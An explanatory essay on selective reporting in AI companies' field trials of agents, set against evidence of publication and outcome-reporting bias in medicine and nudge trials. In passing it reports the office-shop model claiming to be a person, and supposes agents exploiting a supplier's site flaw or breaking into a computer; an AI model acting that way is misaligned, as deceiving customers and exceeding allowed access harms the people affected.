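# Selective Reporting in Company Field Trials of AI Agents, and What Preregistration Could Fix

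## What a field trial of an AI agent is, and how its report can mislead

A field trial of an AI agent is a test in which an AI system does a real job, with real users, money, goods or patients, while people record what happens. AI companies run such trials on their own products in shops, marketplaces, clinics and software teams, and they decide what the public learns of the results. A company reports selectively when it bases that decision on how the results came out. Medicine and the social sciences have struggled with selective reporting for decades. One of their most widely endorsed remedies is preregistration, in which researchers make a time-stamped record of a study's questions, methods and analysis before they know the results.

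Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a simple field trial. For about a month, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on the office chat system. The shop lost money. Anthropic published the loss and a list of the model's mistakes below a summary that included the phrase "how close it was to success".

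Publishing a loss is evidence of Anthropic's candour, but it doesn't show how well one shop represents AI shopkeeping in general. To judge that, a reader would need to know, from outside the story, whether the partners tried other shops or other models in the same shop, and whether they fixed the length of the trial beforehand. The reader would also need to know what result the partners would have called a success on the day the shop opened, and what they measured but left out. These questions matter more as the trials grow. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents traded on behalf of staff in a one-week office marketplace. By August 2026, Claude had managed real employees at a San Francisco store, according to *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026).

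### Agents, field trials and other tests

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal with limited human direction. Definitions vary, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, uses four properties instead of choosing one definition. These are that the system works with little oversight, pursues broad goals that it must break into steps, changes things in the world through its tools, and handles vague instructions across a range of tasks. In practice, the survey's criteria exclude chatbots that only answer questions and require, among other things, that a system can reliably make at least three tool calls on its own.

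The usual way to test AI is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmarks capture a system's immediate output and miss what people do with it. A simulation lets the agent act over time, but in an artificial world. Andon Labs already had a simulation of the shopkeeper's job, Vending-Bench, in which a model runs an imaginary vending business. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) says that simulations "only get you so far", and that the real shop had exposed the company to a great variety of situations it did not expect.

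Field trials have no sharp boundary. The office shop counts as one because its customers and their money were real, but Andon Labs played its wholesaler without telling the model, and the model's email tool could not send real emails. Schwartz and colleagues use "field testing" even more loosely, for studies in which hundreds or thousands of recruited people use an AI system in a sandbox.

Selection is also a problem in system cards, the documents developers publish with a model to describe its test results, risks and safeguards. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, found that recent cards from some of the largest developers give very little information about why the developers included the tests they did, or whether they ran others and left them out. An outsider with access to the model can at least rerun a public benchmark and compare scores, but nobody can repeat a field trial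 that took place in a particular office in a particular month. The company's report may therefore be the only evidence of the trial's results.

Field trials also differ in what they can prove. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the AI, and the difference between the groups' results estimates the AI's effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) says that if the comparison breaks down, researchers can still describe what happened but cannot determine what the AI caused. The office shop trial had no comparison shop run by a person, so its accounts show a loss but not how a person would have done with the same fridge and customers.

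### Where selection enters

At least seven decisions between the idea for a trial and its published report can affect what becomes public, and the results, or a good guess about them, can influence each one.

| Decision | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Which trials to start | Private pilots go badly with new customers, so the company tests its sales agent only on loyal ones. |
| Which trials to stop | A six-month warehouse trial ends in week five, the best week so far. |
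| Which trials to publish | Of four clinic trials, the company writes up the one in which waiting times fell. |
| Which outcomes to report | A support agent answers faster and annoys more customers, and the report covers only speed. |
| Which analysis to use | Leaving out "atypical" days turns a small loss into a small profit. |
| Which finding to headline | "Agent closes 1,000 tickets" stands above a table in which staff reopened 400 of them. |
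| When to publish | A good result appears within a week, and a bad one from the same month a year later. |

Pilots give a company some results before a trial starts, so even its choice of what to trial can make the report misleading. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, considers a researcher who tries fifteen versions of a prompt before settling on one. This is often legitimate design work, but readers need to know about it because the chosen version may have done best by luck.

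The choice of when to end a trial can make an agent with no business skill look successful, even if the company reports every figure accurately. Suppose the agent's shop is equally likely to gain or lose $100 each week. If the company commits to a ten-week trial, the shop ends in profit about 38% of the time. If the company can also stop early, after any week in which the shop is ahead overall, it can report a profit about 75% of the time.

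Publication bias is the tendency for whole studies to be published more often when their results are welcome. Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical research, defines it as publication or non-publication that depends on the nature and direction of the findings. To judge how common this is, a reader needs the denominator, which is the total number of trials, runs or measurements from which the reported ones came. Success at the only clinic tried is a different finding from success at one clinic out of four, but the write-up of the successful clinic could be identical in both cases.

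Outcome-reporting bias occurs within a published study when researchers drop some measured outcomes, add others or change their rank because of the results. The highest-ranked is the primary outcome, the one measure that researchers in a well-planned trial name in advance as the test of success. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, an analysis of research on treatments for depression, describes how researchers swap a failed primary outcome with a successful secondary one. Agent trials offer many chances to do this because software logs nearly everything. Willison's blog post about the office shop, *Project Vend*, quotes the model's instructions, which were to "generate profits" and included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. These instructions set a goal for the agent, but a primary outcome for the trial would be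 a statement from Anthropic, before opening day, of how much profit over what period would count as success.

Even with one outcome, researchers can get different results by choosing a different analysis. Vaccaro examined whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let a number seen earlier pull a later estimate towards it, in 2,430 versions of the same experiment. The results ranged from strong anchoring to its reverse, depending on the model, the prompt, the question and the treatment of outliers. A researcher could pick three models that happened to agree and present them as a check on robustness. Each run took seconds and cost pennies, unlike a clinic trial, so the figure of 2,430 overstates how freely a company can search among field trials. But reanalysing the logs of a finished trial is about as quick and cheap as one of those runs. A company may also have some choice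 over where "before" ends and "after" begins. Anthropic noted that it kept changing the shop's setup throughout, with no clean break between the first phase and the second.

Medical researchers call slanted presentation "spin". *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) defines it as reporting that distorts the interpretation of results, so that readers see them in a more favourable light. A report can include every outcome in its tables and still have spin. Delay in publishing bad results is called time-lag bias. It probably does more damage in AI than in medicine, because after a year's wait a company can truthfully say that the bad result concerns a model it no longer sells.

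### P-values and confidence intervals

Trials with a comparison group often report a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the agent had no effect and every other assumption of the analysis held. The p-value is not the probability that the agent has no effect. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is 0.05 or lower.

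A 95% confidence interval is a range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers ran many sound studies and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. In a hypothetical trial, an agent saves staff 12% of their time, with an interval from −2% to 26%. That range includes both a slight slowdown and a large gain.

Trained people misread both. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with over 15,000 participants and found the errors in every group, including statisticians and teachers of statistics.

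*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) points out that a p-value assumes nobody used the results to decide which analyses to present. This assumption matters most for selective reporting, but reports seldom mention it. If an agent has no effect and a company measures twenty independent outcomes, the chance that at least one reaches p ≤ 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the company reported only that outcome, the p-value would be calculated correctly but would provide almost no evidence that the agent had an effect.

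*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, which lowers the chance of at least one false positive to about 10%. With two hundred outcomes, that chance is back up to 63%, so a strict threshold helps only readers who also know how many outcomes the company tested. Confidence intervals have the same problem, because the 95% applies to all the intervals researchers calculate, and the ones a company chooses to publish may contain the true value much less often.

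### Selection, fraud and secrecy

Unlike fraud, which puts false data into the record, selective reporting can mislead with data that are all true. *Reducing bias and improving transparency in medical research* counts withholding as reporting bias whether or not anyone means to mislead. A team may drop a terrible week because it honestly believes the payment system was faulty, but never think to check the payment system in a good week. The reported average is then too high, even though nobody has lied. Selection becomes deception when the company makes a false statement about it, for example that an outcome it picked afterwards was the planned one.

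Companies also have sound reasons to withhold some information. Publishing details of an unrepaired security hole invites attacks, and customers and patients have a right to privacy. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, can reveal information that helps people cause harm. Schwartz and colleagues want guidelines for sharing red-team findings openly that account for possible misuse.

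A useful test of whether an omission is justified is whether the company would have withheld the same information if the result had been flattering. Patients' names clearly meet this test, since a company would withhold them whatever the result. Security is harder to judge, because a trial in which an agent broke into somebody's computer is both dangerous to describe and embarrassing. Even then, the company can usually withhold the method but report that it ran twelve trials, described nine and withheld three for security, so that readers can allow for the missing three.

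Complete silence is worse, because readers can't tell whether a company kept quiet about a test or never ran one. Staufer and colleagues ran into this problem in their index, where they write "None" if they confirmed that something does not exist and "None found" if they could find no public information. There was no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries.

### Deciding in advance

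Preregistration means making the decisions before anyone can know which choices will make the product look good. Its core is the analysis plan, which fixes the statistical tests, exclusions and comparisons. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) is an ordinary example. It specified its hypotheses, design and analysis plan before collecting data from 259 clinicians. The study compared decisions made without AI, with all of an AI's predictions, and with potentially harmful predictions withheld.

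With a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and accepts the paper before the results exist, so a disappointing result cannot prevent publication. Neither practice is routine in AI. *Reproducibility* (2025) noted that venues for AI research do not require preregistration.

Unplanned findings are still worth reporting under these rules. An exploratory finding comes from looking through the data, and it suggests a hypothesis without testing it. In the office shop, for example, the model claimed around 1 April 2025 to be a person and promised to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. No one would have listed that as an outcome in advance, so a report limited to planned outcomes would have omitted it. Anthropic described the episode at length and cautioned against predicting the future economy from one example. Vaccaro asks researchers to label such findings as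 exploratory and, where they seem to matter, to run a separate preregistered study to see whether they hold up.

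## How often results go missing in medicine and social science

Researchers can count unreported results only if a separate record lists every planned outcome or every trial. Ethics committees, a drug regulator, two "nudge units" that run trials for US government agencies, and a company that sells energy-saving programmes have kept such records, and researchers have compared several of them with the publicly reported results.

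### Outcomes missing from published trials

When an ethics committee approves a medical trial, it keeps the protocol, the written plan of what the researchers will measure and how. For *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (2004), Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues searched the 1994 and 1995 files of the committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg and found protocols for 274 randomised trials. Researchers had never started, finished or published 172 of these trials. The team compared the protocols for the other 102 with the 122 journal articles those trials had produced, covering 3,736 outcomes in all.

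In the median trial, the articles gave too little data on half of the benefit outcomes and 65% of the harm outcomes to include them in a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of several studies). Sometimes only the margin of error was missing, but for 71% of the trials that measured benefits, the articles gave no results for at least one benefit outcome.

Statistically significant results were more likely to be reported in full. For benefits, the odds of full reporting were 2.4 times as high for significant outcomes as for non-significant ones (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 4.0). Fully reporting 71% of significant outcomes and 50% of the others, for example, would give about that ratio. For harms, the ratio was 4.7 (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 12.0), but only 18 trials had enough variation in their reporting to be included in the estimate.

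The study's best-known finding is that 51 of the 82 trials that defined a primary outcome (62%) had a major discrepancy between protocol and article. Researchers had demoted a planned primary outcome in 26 trials, dropped one in 20, promoted a lesser outcome in 12 and introduced a new one in 11. None of the articles mentioned a change to the protocol. The changes favoured significant results in 16 trials and non-significant results in 14, and in the rest the direction was mixed or unclear. Some protocols were also badly written. The 62% is therefore better evidence that researchers didn't treat their plans as binding than that they were cheating.

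Chan and colleagues also asked the researchers whether they had left any outcomes unreported. Of the 49 who replied, 42 said no, and the documents contradicted all 42. Asking the people who ran a trial may therefore be an unreliable way to check it.

By 2015 the rules had become much stricter. Leading medical journals had endorsed CONSORT, a reporting standard that requires authors to report every planned outcome and disclose any changes. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested whether this worked by checking all 67 trials that five leading journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each article with a protocol or registry entry from before the trial began, and counted a switched outcome as correctly reported if the article disclosed the switch.

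Even so, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) broke the standard. The articles correctly reported 76% of planned primary outcomes and 55% of planned secondary ones, and they added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without identifying them as new. One missing secondary outcome was enough for a trial to count towards the 87%, and the team didn't judge whether the changes made the treatment look better. Thirteen trials (19%) left out at least one planned primary outcome altogether. Goldacre and colleagues also cite a review of 27 earlier studies, in which the median share of trials with a discrepancy in a primary outcome was 31%, half of the Danish figure. The rate depends a lot on which trials researchers check and what they count.

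The COMPare team then sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* published all of theirs online. *The Lancet* printed 80%, after an average of 150 days. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* rejected every letter. Editors at the *New England Journal* said they had no space for all the planned outcomes, but the trials they published included an average of 2.9 undeclared new outcomes. They also said any interested reader could compare the article with the protocol, which took the team between one and seven hours per trial.

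The editors of *Annals* made a better objection, that planned outcomes sometimes turn out to be poor ones and prespecification is "not an altar at which to worship". This is true, but CONSORT already lets authors change an outcome if they disclose the change. The COMPare team itself added two outcomes at the end of its study and declared both.

### Whole trials missing

Protocols can reveal a missing outcome, but researchers need the results of an unpublished trial to see what happened in it. For drugs sold in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often has those results. A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use to support a new drug, fix the methods in advance, and later submit the results those methods produced and the raw data.

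Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants in 12,564 patients and searched for the matching journal articles.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
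| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

These articles presented 48 of 51 trials (94%) as positive, but in the FDA's files 38 of 74 (51%) were positive. Publication bias and outcome-reporting bias contributed about equally to the difference. Leaving out the unpublished trials would alone have raised the share of positive results from 51% to 73% (37 of 51). Eleven articles presented an unfavourable trial as a success, which raised the share to 94%. Nine of those articles omitted the failed primary outcome, and the other two gave a better result more prominence.

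Selective reporting had a smaller effect on how strong the drugs appeared. Turner's team measured the average advantage over placebo in standard deviations, a common scale for comparing trials that use different questionnaires. The advantage was 0.31 in the FDA data and 0.41 in the journals, an increase of 32%. For individual drugs the increase ranged from 11% to 69%. Every drug still beat placebo when the team pooled all of that drug's trials, so selective reporting had exaggerated a real effect. This exaggeration was hard to detect from the articles alone. In *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, the usual graphical check for missing small trials showed nothing odd for any of the 12 drugs.

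Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. They may also have counted a few trials as unpublished that appeared only in articles covering several trials. The problem has since shrunk, at least for antidepressants. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis with 30 trials of four newer drugs, after rules on trial registration had tightened. The exaggeration had halved, from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations. But eight of the 15 newer trials that the FDA did not consider positive were still either unpublished or written up as successes.

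### Does company funding make it worse?

The Danish study gives little support for blaming commercial interests, even though companies paid for all the antidepressant trials. Industry had fully funded 55% of the Danish trials, and Chan and colleagues found no significant link between the source of funding and the amount of bias in reporting outcomes. However, the main comparison included only 50 trials, so they could easily have missed one.

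A much larger body of evidence does show a difference in results. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with those with other sponsors. The manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first figure and low for the second.

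The reviewers checked the usual sources of bias and didn't find the cause there. Manufacturers' studies did no worse than other studies on selective outcome reporting or on how they assigned patients to groups. They did better on blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who receives which treatment. However, their conclusions matched their own results less often.

This pattern could arise because manufacturers compare their products with weak rivals, interpret mediocre results generously, or are good at picking products that work. Cochrane's figures can't distinguish between these explanations, but they mean that a company trial can pass every standard check of its methods and still belong to a group of trials that tends to favour the sponsor.

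### When an organisation keeps every result

Like government nudge units, AI companies running field trials test their own ideas on real people, often with a partner, and most of their trials never become academic papers. A nudge changes how a choice is presented, such as through a clearer letter or a reminder, without forbidding any option or significantly changing the financial incentives.

DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, studied trials run by two of the largest nudge units in the United States. The Office of Evaluation Sciences advises federal agencies, and the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team worked mainly with cities. Both had recorded every trial in an internal registry, whatever the result, and shared these records with the two economists. From their start in 2015 to July 2019, the units had run 165 trials, 87% of which had never appeared in a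 working paper or journal. DellaVigna and Linos analysed the 126 that were randomised and measured a comparable yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a person got vaccinated. These trials involved over 23 million people. For comparison, the economists applied the same criteria to two published collections of nudge research, which left 26 trials from academic journals.

The average nudge increased the share of people who did the desired thing by 8.7 percentage points in trials published in journals, but by 1.4 points in the nudge units' complete records.

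Omission explains only part of this gap, because the nudges also differed. Academics more often approached people in person, for instance, which tends to work better than an email. DellaVigna and Linos used a statistical model to divide up the gap, attributing 60–70% to selective publication and most of the rest to the kinds of nudge. They estimated that a trial with a significant result was ten times as likely to reach a journal as one without. Without this selection, the academic average would have been about 3.9 points, although the standard error of 1.9 makes this a rough figure. Selection occurs both when researchers don't write up a disappointing trial and when editors reject one.

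Small trials made the filter much more harmful. The median academic nudge had 484 people in its treatment group, and the median nudge in the units had 10,006. With the precision of the typical academic trial, an observed effect has to reach roughly 4.4 points to be statistically significant. If the nudge's true effect is 1.4 points, the trial can produce a significant positive result only when chance inflates the observed effect to about triple that. In the units' trials the threshold was only about 0.6 points, so a nudge with the same true effect could usually reach it without luck. If every trial were published, overestimates and underestimates would balance, and small trials would be imprecise but not misleading on average.

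In a small, informal survey, the economists also asked 66 academics and 28 practitioners working in nudge units to predict the units' average result before seeing it. The median academic guessed 4.0 points, and the median practitioner guessed 1.95. The practitioners' lower guess would make sense if they had seen many trials that the academics had no chance to read about.

### How site selection works

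Opower, a US company, sent households letters on behalf of their electricity utilities, comparing their electricity use with that of similar homes nearby and giving tips for saving energy. It ran nearly all its programmes as randomised trials. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) covers the results of all 111 trials that had started by February 2013, which included 8.6 million households. The early results were misleading even though no trial was missing from this set.

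In the first ten trials, the letters cut electricity use by about 1.7% in the first year, compared with an average of about 1.26% in the next 101. Although the first ten were good experiments, with 508,000 households spread around the country, they overstated the later effect by roughly a third.

Selection began when Opower was recruiting utilities. Its founders first approached people they knew, then called other utilities they thought might be interested. They talked to between 50 and 100 utilities to sign the first ten. Those that agreed tended to serve richer and more environmentally minded areas, where customers also responded more strongly to the letters. For-profit utilities mostly waited until the early results were in and the states had tightened their conservation rules. Their customers saved less energy, perhaps because they were less inclined to trust or use information from the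 utility.

Each utility then chose which households would get the letters. Many started with heavy users, who have more electricity to save, and extended the programme to other customers if it went well. Savings therefore fell over time even within the same utility. Journalists and consultants, meanwhile, generalised from the early sites. Allcott quotes a media report that Opower had "consistently achieved energy savings of around 2 percent".

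This could happen without anyone hiding anything. Allcott points out that it is sensible for a company to start with the most responsive customers when it can't yet serve everyone. The mistake is to treat those customers as typical, and it is hard to correct afterwards. Even after Allcott used detailed data on the first ten sites to adjust for differences in house size, electric heating and other household characteristics, the predictions for the later sites were 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points too high. In a nationwide programme, an error of that size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

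Medicine has the same problem. Allcott describes two large trials of an operation to clear the main artery in the neck, which admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. The trials went well and use of the operation nearly doubled, but death rates were significantly higher at hospitals that had not taken part, so drugs might have been better for some patients there.

Site selection can also make a product look worse than it is. An organisation keen to try new things may already have made the easy improvements, which leaves less for the next product to add. Opower is a single case, so it can't show which direction of bias is more common.

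### What carries over to trials of AI agents

The fact that 22 of 36 unfavourable antidepressant trials went unpublished doesn't show how many unfavourable agent trials an AI company has in its files. The mechanisms are easier to apply to AI companies than these rates. Selecting small trials by their results exaggerates the findings, whether the trials test a drug or a shopkeeping agent. Site selection probably biases agent trials directly too, because the first clinic or software team to accept an agent is likely to be unusually enthusiastic and technically capable. In Anthropic's office shop, even the direction of the bias is hard to guess, because the customers may have been more patient with an AI than the general public, or keener to find its weak points.

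The biggest practical difference is in the records that outsiders can use.

| Study | Record that made the comparison possible | Nearest equivalent for an agent trial |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Protocols held by ethics committees | Ethics files, if a hospital or university took part |
| Turner and colleagues | Results that drug companies gave the FDA | None for a typical shop, marketplace or software team |
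| Goldacre and colleagues | Public protocols and trial registries | A preregistration, if the company made one |
| DellaVigna and Linos | The nudge units' internal registries | The company's own list of trials, if it keeps one and opens it |
| Allcott | Opower's results from all 111 sites | Results from every customer, if the company shares them |

Most of the equivalents depend on the company's cooperation. Organisations do sometimes cooperate, as the nudge units and Opower did, but those that open their files may well have less to hide than those that don't.

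Companies also publish much of their work on their own websites, where no journal editor can reject a dull result. This removes one cause of missing trials in medicine, but it also removes the outside reviewers who might ask about a missing outcome. There are also few agent trials to study, whereas Turner's team could see a pattern because they had 74 trials of similar products with similar goals. If a company has run four trials and published three, the missing one might have been a disaster, or a pilot that ended when a partner went out of business, and the publication rate can't show which.

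Finally, AI agents change during a study much more than pills or letters do. Opower's letters kept the same basic design from site to site, so Allcott could reasonably attribute most of the decline in savings to the sites. An AI company may replace the model between its first clinic and its tenth. If the later clinics are harder but the newer model is better, the results could stay level, and the company might conclude that its early success had carried over to ordinary clinics. To check this, it would have to run the old model at some of the later clinics as well.

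## Why companies publish some results and withhold others

A government nudge unit loses little when one of its letters fails, but an AI company sells the product it is testing, so it has strong reasons to withhold bad results. It also has reasons to publish some of them, a few of which are just as commercial. Knowing both sets of reasons helps an outsider guess what is missing from a company's reports, and whether the missing results would make the product look better or worse.

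### Reasons to keep quiet

The most obvious reason to withhold a result is that it could hurt sales. Suppose two companies sell scheduling agents to clinics, and only one reports how often its agent double-books patients. Clinics may well buy the other agent, even if it makes the mistake more often. Investors can react the same way, and the pressure to withhold results is probably greatest just before a company goes public. A company lobbying against a new rule also has little reason to publish evidence that the rule is needed.

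Liability can discourage companies from doing research at all. Several US lawsuits accuse Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, of harming young users. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites Meta's own research, including a 2019 presentation that said "addiction is common on IG" (Instagram), as evidence that the company's public denials may have been untrue. A company lawyer who reads that order might advise keeping the next study confidential, or not running it. Not running it is worse for the public, because there is then no result for a leak or court case to uncover.

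Companies also worry that outsiders will misread what they publish. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports a senior Meta analyst's testimony that the company should not release its user research, because a famous leak had shown that it would be "misinterpreted and misrepresented". That worry is fair for a single slide without its context, but it is a weaker argument against publishing a full report, which would include the context.

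A detailed report can also show rivals which prompts, tools and safeguards work. Keeping methods secret is often legitimate, but it is easy to claim more secrecy than is justified. In the Meta case, both sides asked the court to seal documents, and the judge found many of the requests based on "confidential" or "proprietary" information too broad.

One reason is staff time. Writing up a finished trial takes time that the team could spend on the next one, and a busy team will probably start with its most interesting results. The two US nudge units had no product to sell, yet most of their trials never appeared in a paper. A missing result therefore doesn't prove that anyone wanted to hide it.

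### Reasons to publish bad news

Regulators and customers have more reason to believe a company's good results if they have also seen it report bad ones. A reputation for safety can help sell agents to cautious buyers such as hospitals and banks. Publishing can also help a company recruit and keep researchers, since many want to publish their work and may leave an employer that prevents it.

Publishing bad results can also influence policy. A company that already tests its agents thoroughly may benefit from a law that makes its rivals do the same, and evidence that agents are dangerous strengthens the case for that law.

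Some failures are also good publicity. If a purchasing agent finds and exploits a flaw in a supplier's website to order goods for free, the company can report a safety failure, but potential customers will also notice how capable the agent is. A report that an agent forgot what was in the stockroom is less flattering. Reporting failures caused by incompetence, such as the losses at Anthropic's office shop, is therefore better evidence of candour than reporting failures that demonstrate a model's skill.

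Finally, somebody else may reveal the result first. Employees leak documents and courts order companies to hand them over, and the company then has to explain both the result and why it withheld it. A company will worry about this more if it expects to be found out soon. The Meta study described below dates from 2020 and became widely known in November 2025. Within five years, an AI company would have replaced the tested model several times.

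### OpenAI's economic research

OpenAI employs economists to study how AI affects work. In December 2025 WIRED reported, citing four sources, that the company had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms. Insiders said OpenAI preferred to promote positive findings, such as an estimate that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day, according to eWeek's summary of the WIRED report, *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025).

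One of the economists, Tom Cunningham, left in September. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. WIRED's sources said at least one other member of the team had also left.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* notes, citing WIRED's report, that OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, reports to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, who made his name in political damage control. The economists therefore work under an executive whose job includes managing the company's public image, though this doesn't show that Lehane blocked anything.

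OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the work covered disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had already answered Cunningham in a message to staff seen by WIRED. Kwon wrote that OpenAI should still talk about hard subjects, but that it was "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world" and had to take responsibility for outcomes. Kwon was denying that any subject was off limits, but he conceded part of Cunningham's point by accepting that OpenAI's position in the industry affects how it should handle hard subjects.

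Cunningham's job at OpenAI and departure are well established. The METR staff page *Tom Cunningham* confirms that Cunningham worked on OpenAI's economic research team before joining METR, an AI evaluation organisation. The claim that OpenAI held back negative findings is less certain. It depends mainly on anonymous sources, and neither eWeek nor Gizmodo identifies a finished study that the company refused to publish. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI buried results, avoided certain questions, or edited drafts more heavily than the economists liked.

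An earlier departure fits the second of these explanations best. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research, left in October 2024, complaining that it was hard to publish on "all the topics that are important to me". Brundage attributed this to OpenAI's prominence, which meant that people reviewed its output from many angles. Brundage was describing a limit on topics, which would apply before anyone knew the results. Fortune (2024) connects the complaint with an episode in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, criticised a board member, Helen Toner, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company. In that case Altman objected to the content, although the paper was published.

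OpenAI has published more on jobs since the dispute. In April 2026, its *Modeling an AI jobs transition* sorted 921 occupations, covering 148 million US jobs, by whether they faced automation, reorganisation, growth or little change. OpenAI filed it under "Global Affairs" on its website, which suggests it was meant at least partly for policymakers. In November, *Work at the Frontier*, OpenAI's study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, reported that demand for freelance work was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets.

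These publications make it hard to argue that OpenAI avoids the subject of job losses altogether. But OpenAI chose the questions and decided what to release, so the publications can't show whether it withheld its most worrying findings. Outsiders can do more with OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026), a release of data on 165 work activities across nearly 100 countries, because they can run their own analyses. However, the data describe what people use ChatGPT for and would not identify someone who had lost a job to AI.

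### Meta's study of people who stopped using Facebook

Meta's case involves an identifiable study with a known result. The study concerned a social network, not an AI agent, but any company running a field trial could face the same decision.

The study became public through a lawsuit in which US school districts accuse Meta and other social media companies of harming their pupils. In November 2025 the districts' lawyers filed *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a 235-page argument against ending the case without a trial. The lawyers wrote it to win the case, and they chose which of Meta's internal messages to quote.

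Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), a version of a Reuters story, reports that Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a project code-named Mercury to measure the effect of deactivating Facebook. According to internal documents the lawyers found, people who stopped using it for a week "reported lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison". The districts allege that Meta then called off further work, did not publish the findings, and dismissed them internally as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. One researcher wrote that the study did show a "causal impact on social comparison". Another employee worried that keeping quiet would resemble the tobacco industry's silence about cigarettes.

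A correction at the top of Horwitz (2025), *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*, removed a reference to Instagram from the description of the research, so the result should not be quoted as a finding about Instagram.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. Morris quotes Stone's fuller online explanation in *Allegations against Meta*. The study had apparently failed to overcome "expectation effects", in which people's beliefs influence how they feel. Stone said that people who already thought Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it, as other published studies had found, and that this showed nothing about Facebook's own effect.

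Both sides therefore agree that Meta ran the study and that people felt better after leaving Facebook, but they disagree about why Meta stopped it and what the result meant. Stone's objection is serious, because people who give up Facebook for a week know they are doing it. But it isn't a good reason to withhold the result. As Stone pointed out, other researchers had published studies with the same weakness, and Meta could have published its own with a warning.

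If expectations made people feel better after quitting, a finding of no improvement would have been more convincing than a finding of improvement, because it would have appeared despite that bias. Meta could therefore honestly have treated the two results differently, so even if it would have published a more flattering result, that wouldn't show it withheld this one dishonestly. Outsiders could have checked its reasons if the team had written down in advance how it would measure expectation effects and how large they would have to be for the study to count as a failure.

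The districts also allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. The quoted results are for people who left Facebook and include no separate figure for teenage girls, so they don't prove on their own that this statement was false.

The court rulings so far do not settle what happened to Project Mercury. In *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*, the judge refused to end the claims of one district, Breathitt County in Kentucky, without a trial. In June 2026 the same court refused a similar request from Meta in a parallel case brought by 29 states. At this stage a judge must draw every justified inference in favour of the side that wants a trial, so the rulings show only that a jury could reasonably find against the companies. The states' trial began in August but ended within days, when Meta agreed to settle claims by 47 states for $17 billion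 (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*), about one month of its 2025 revenue.

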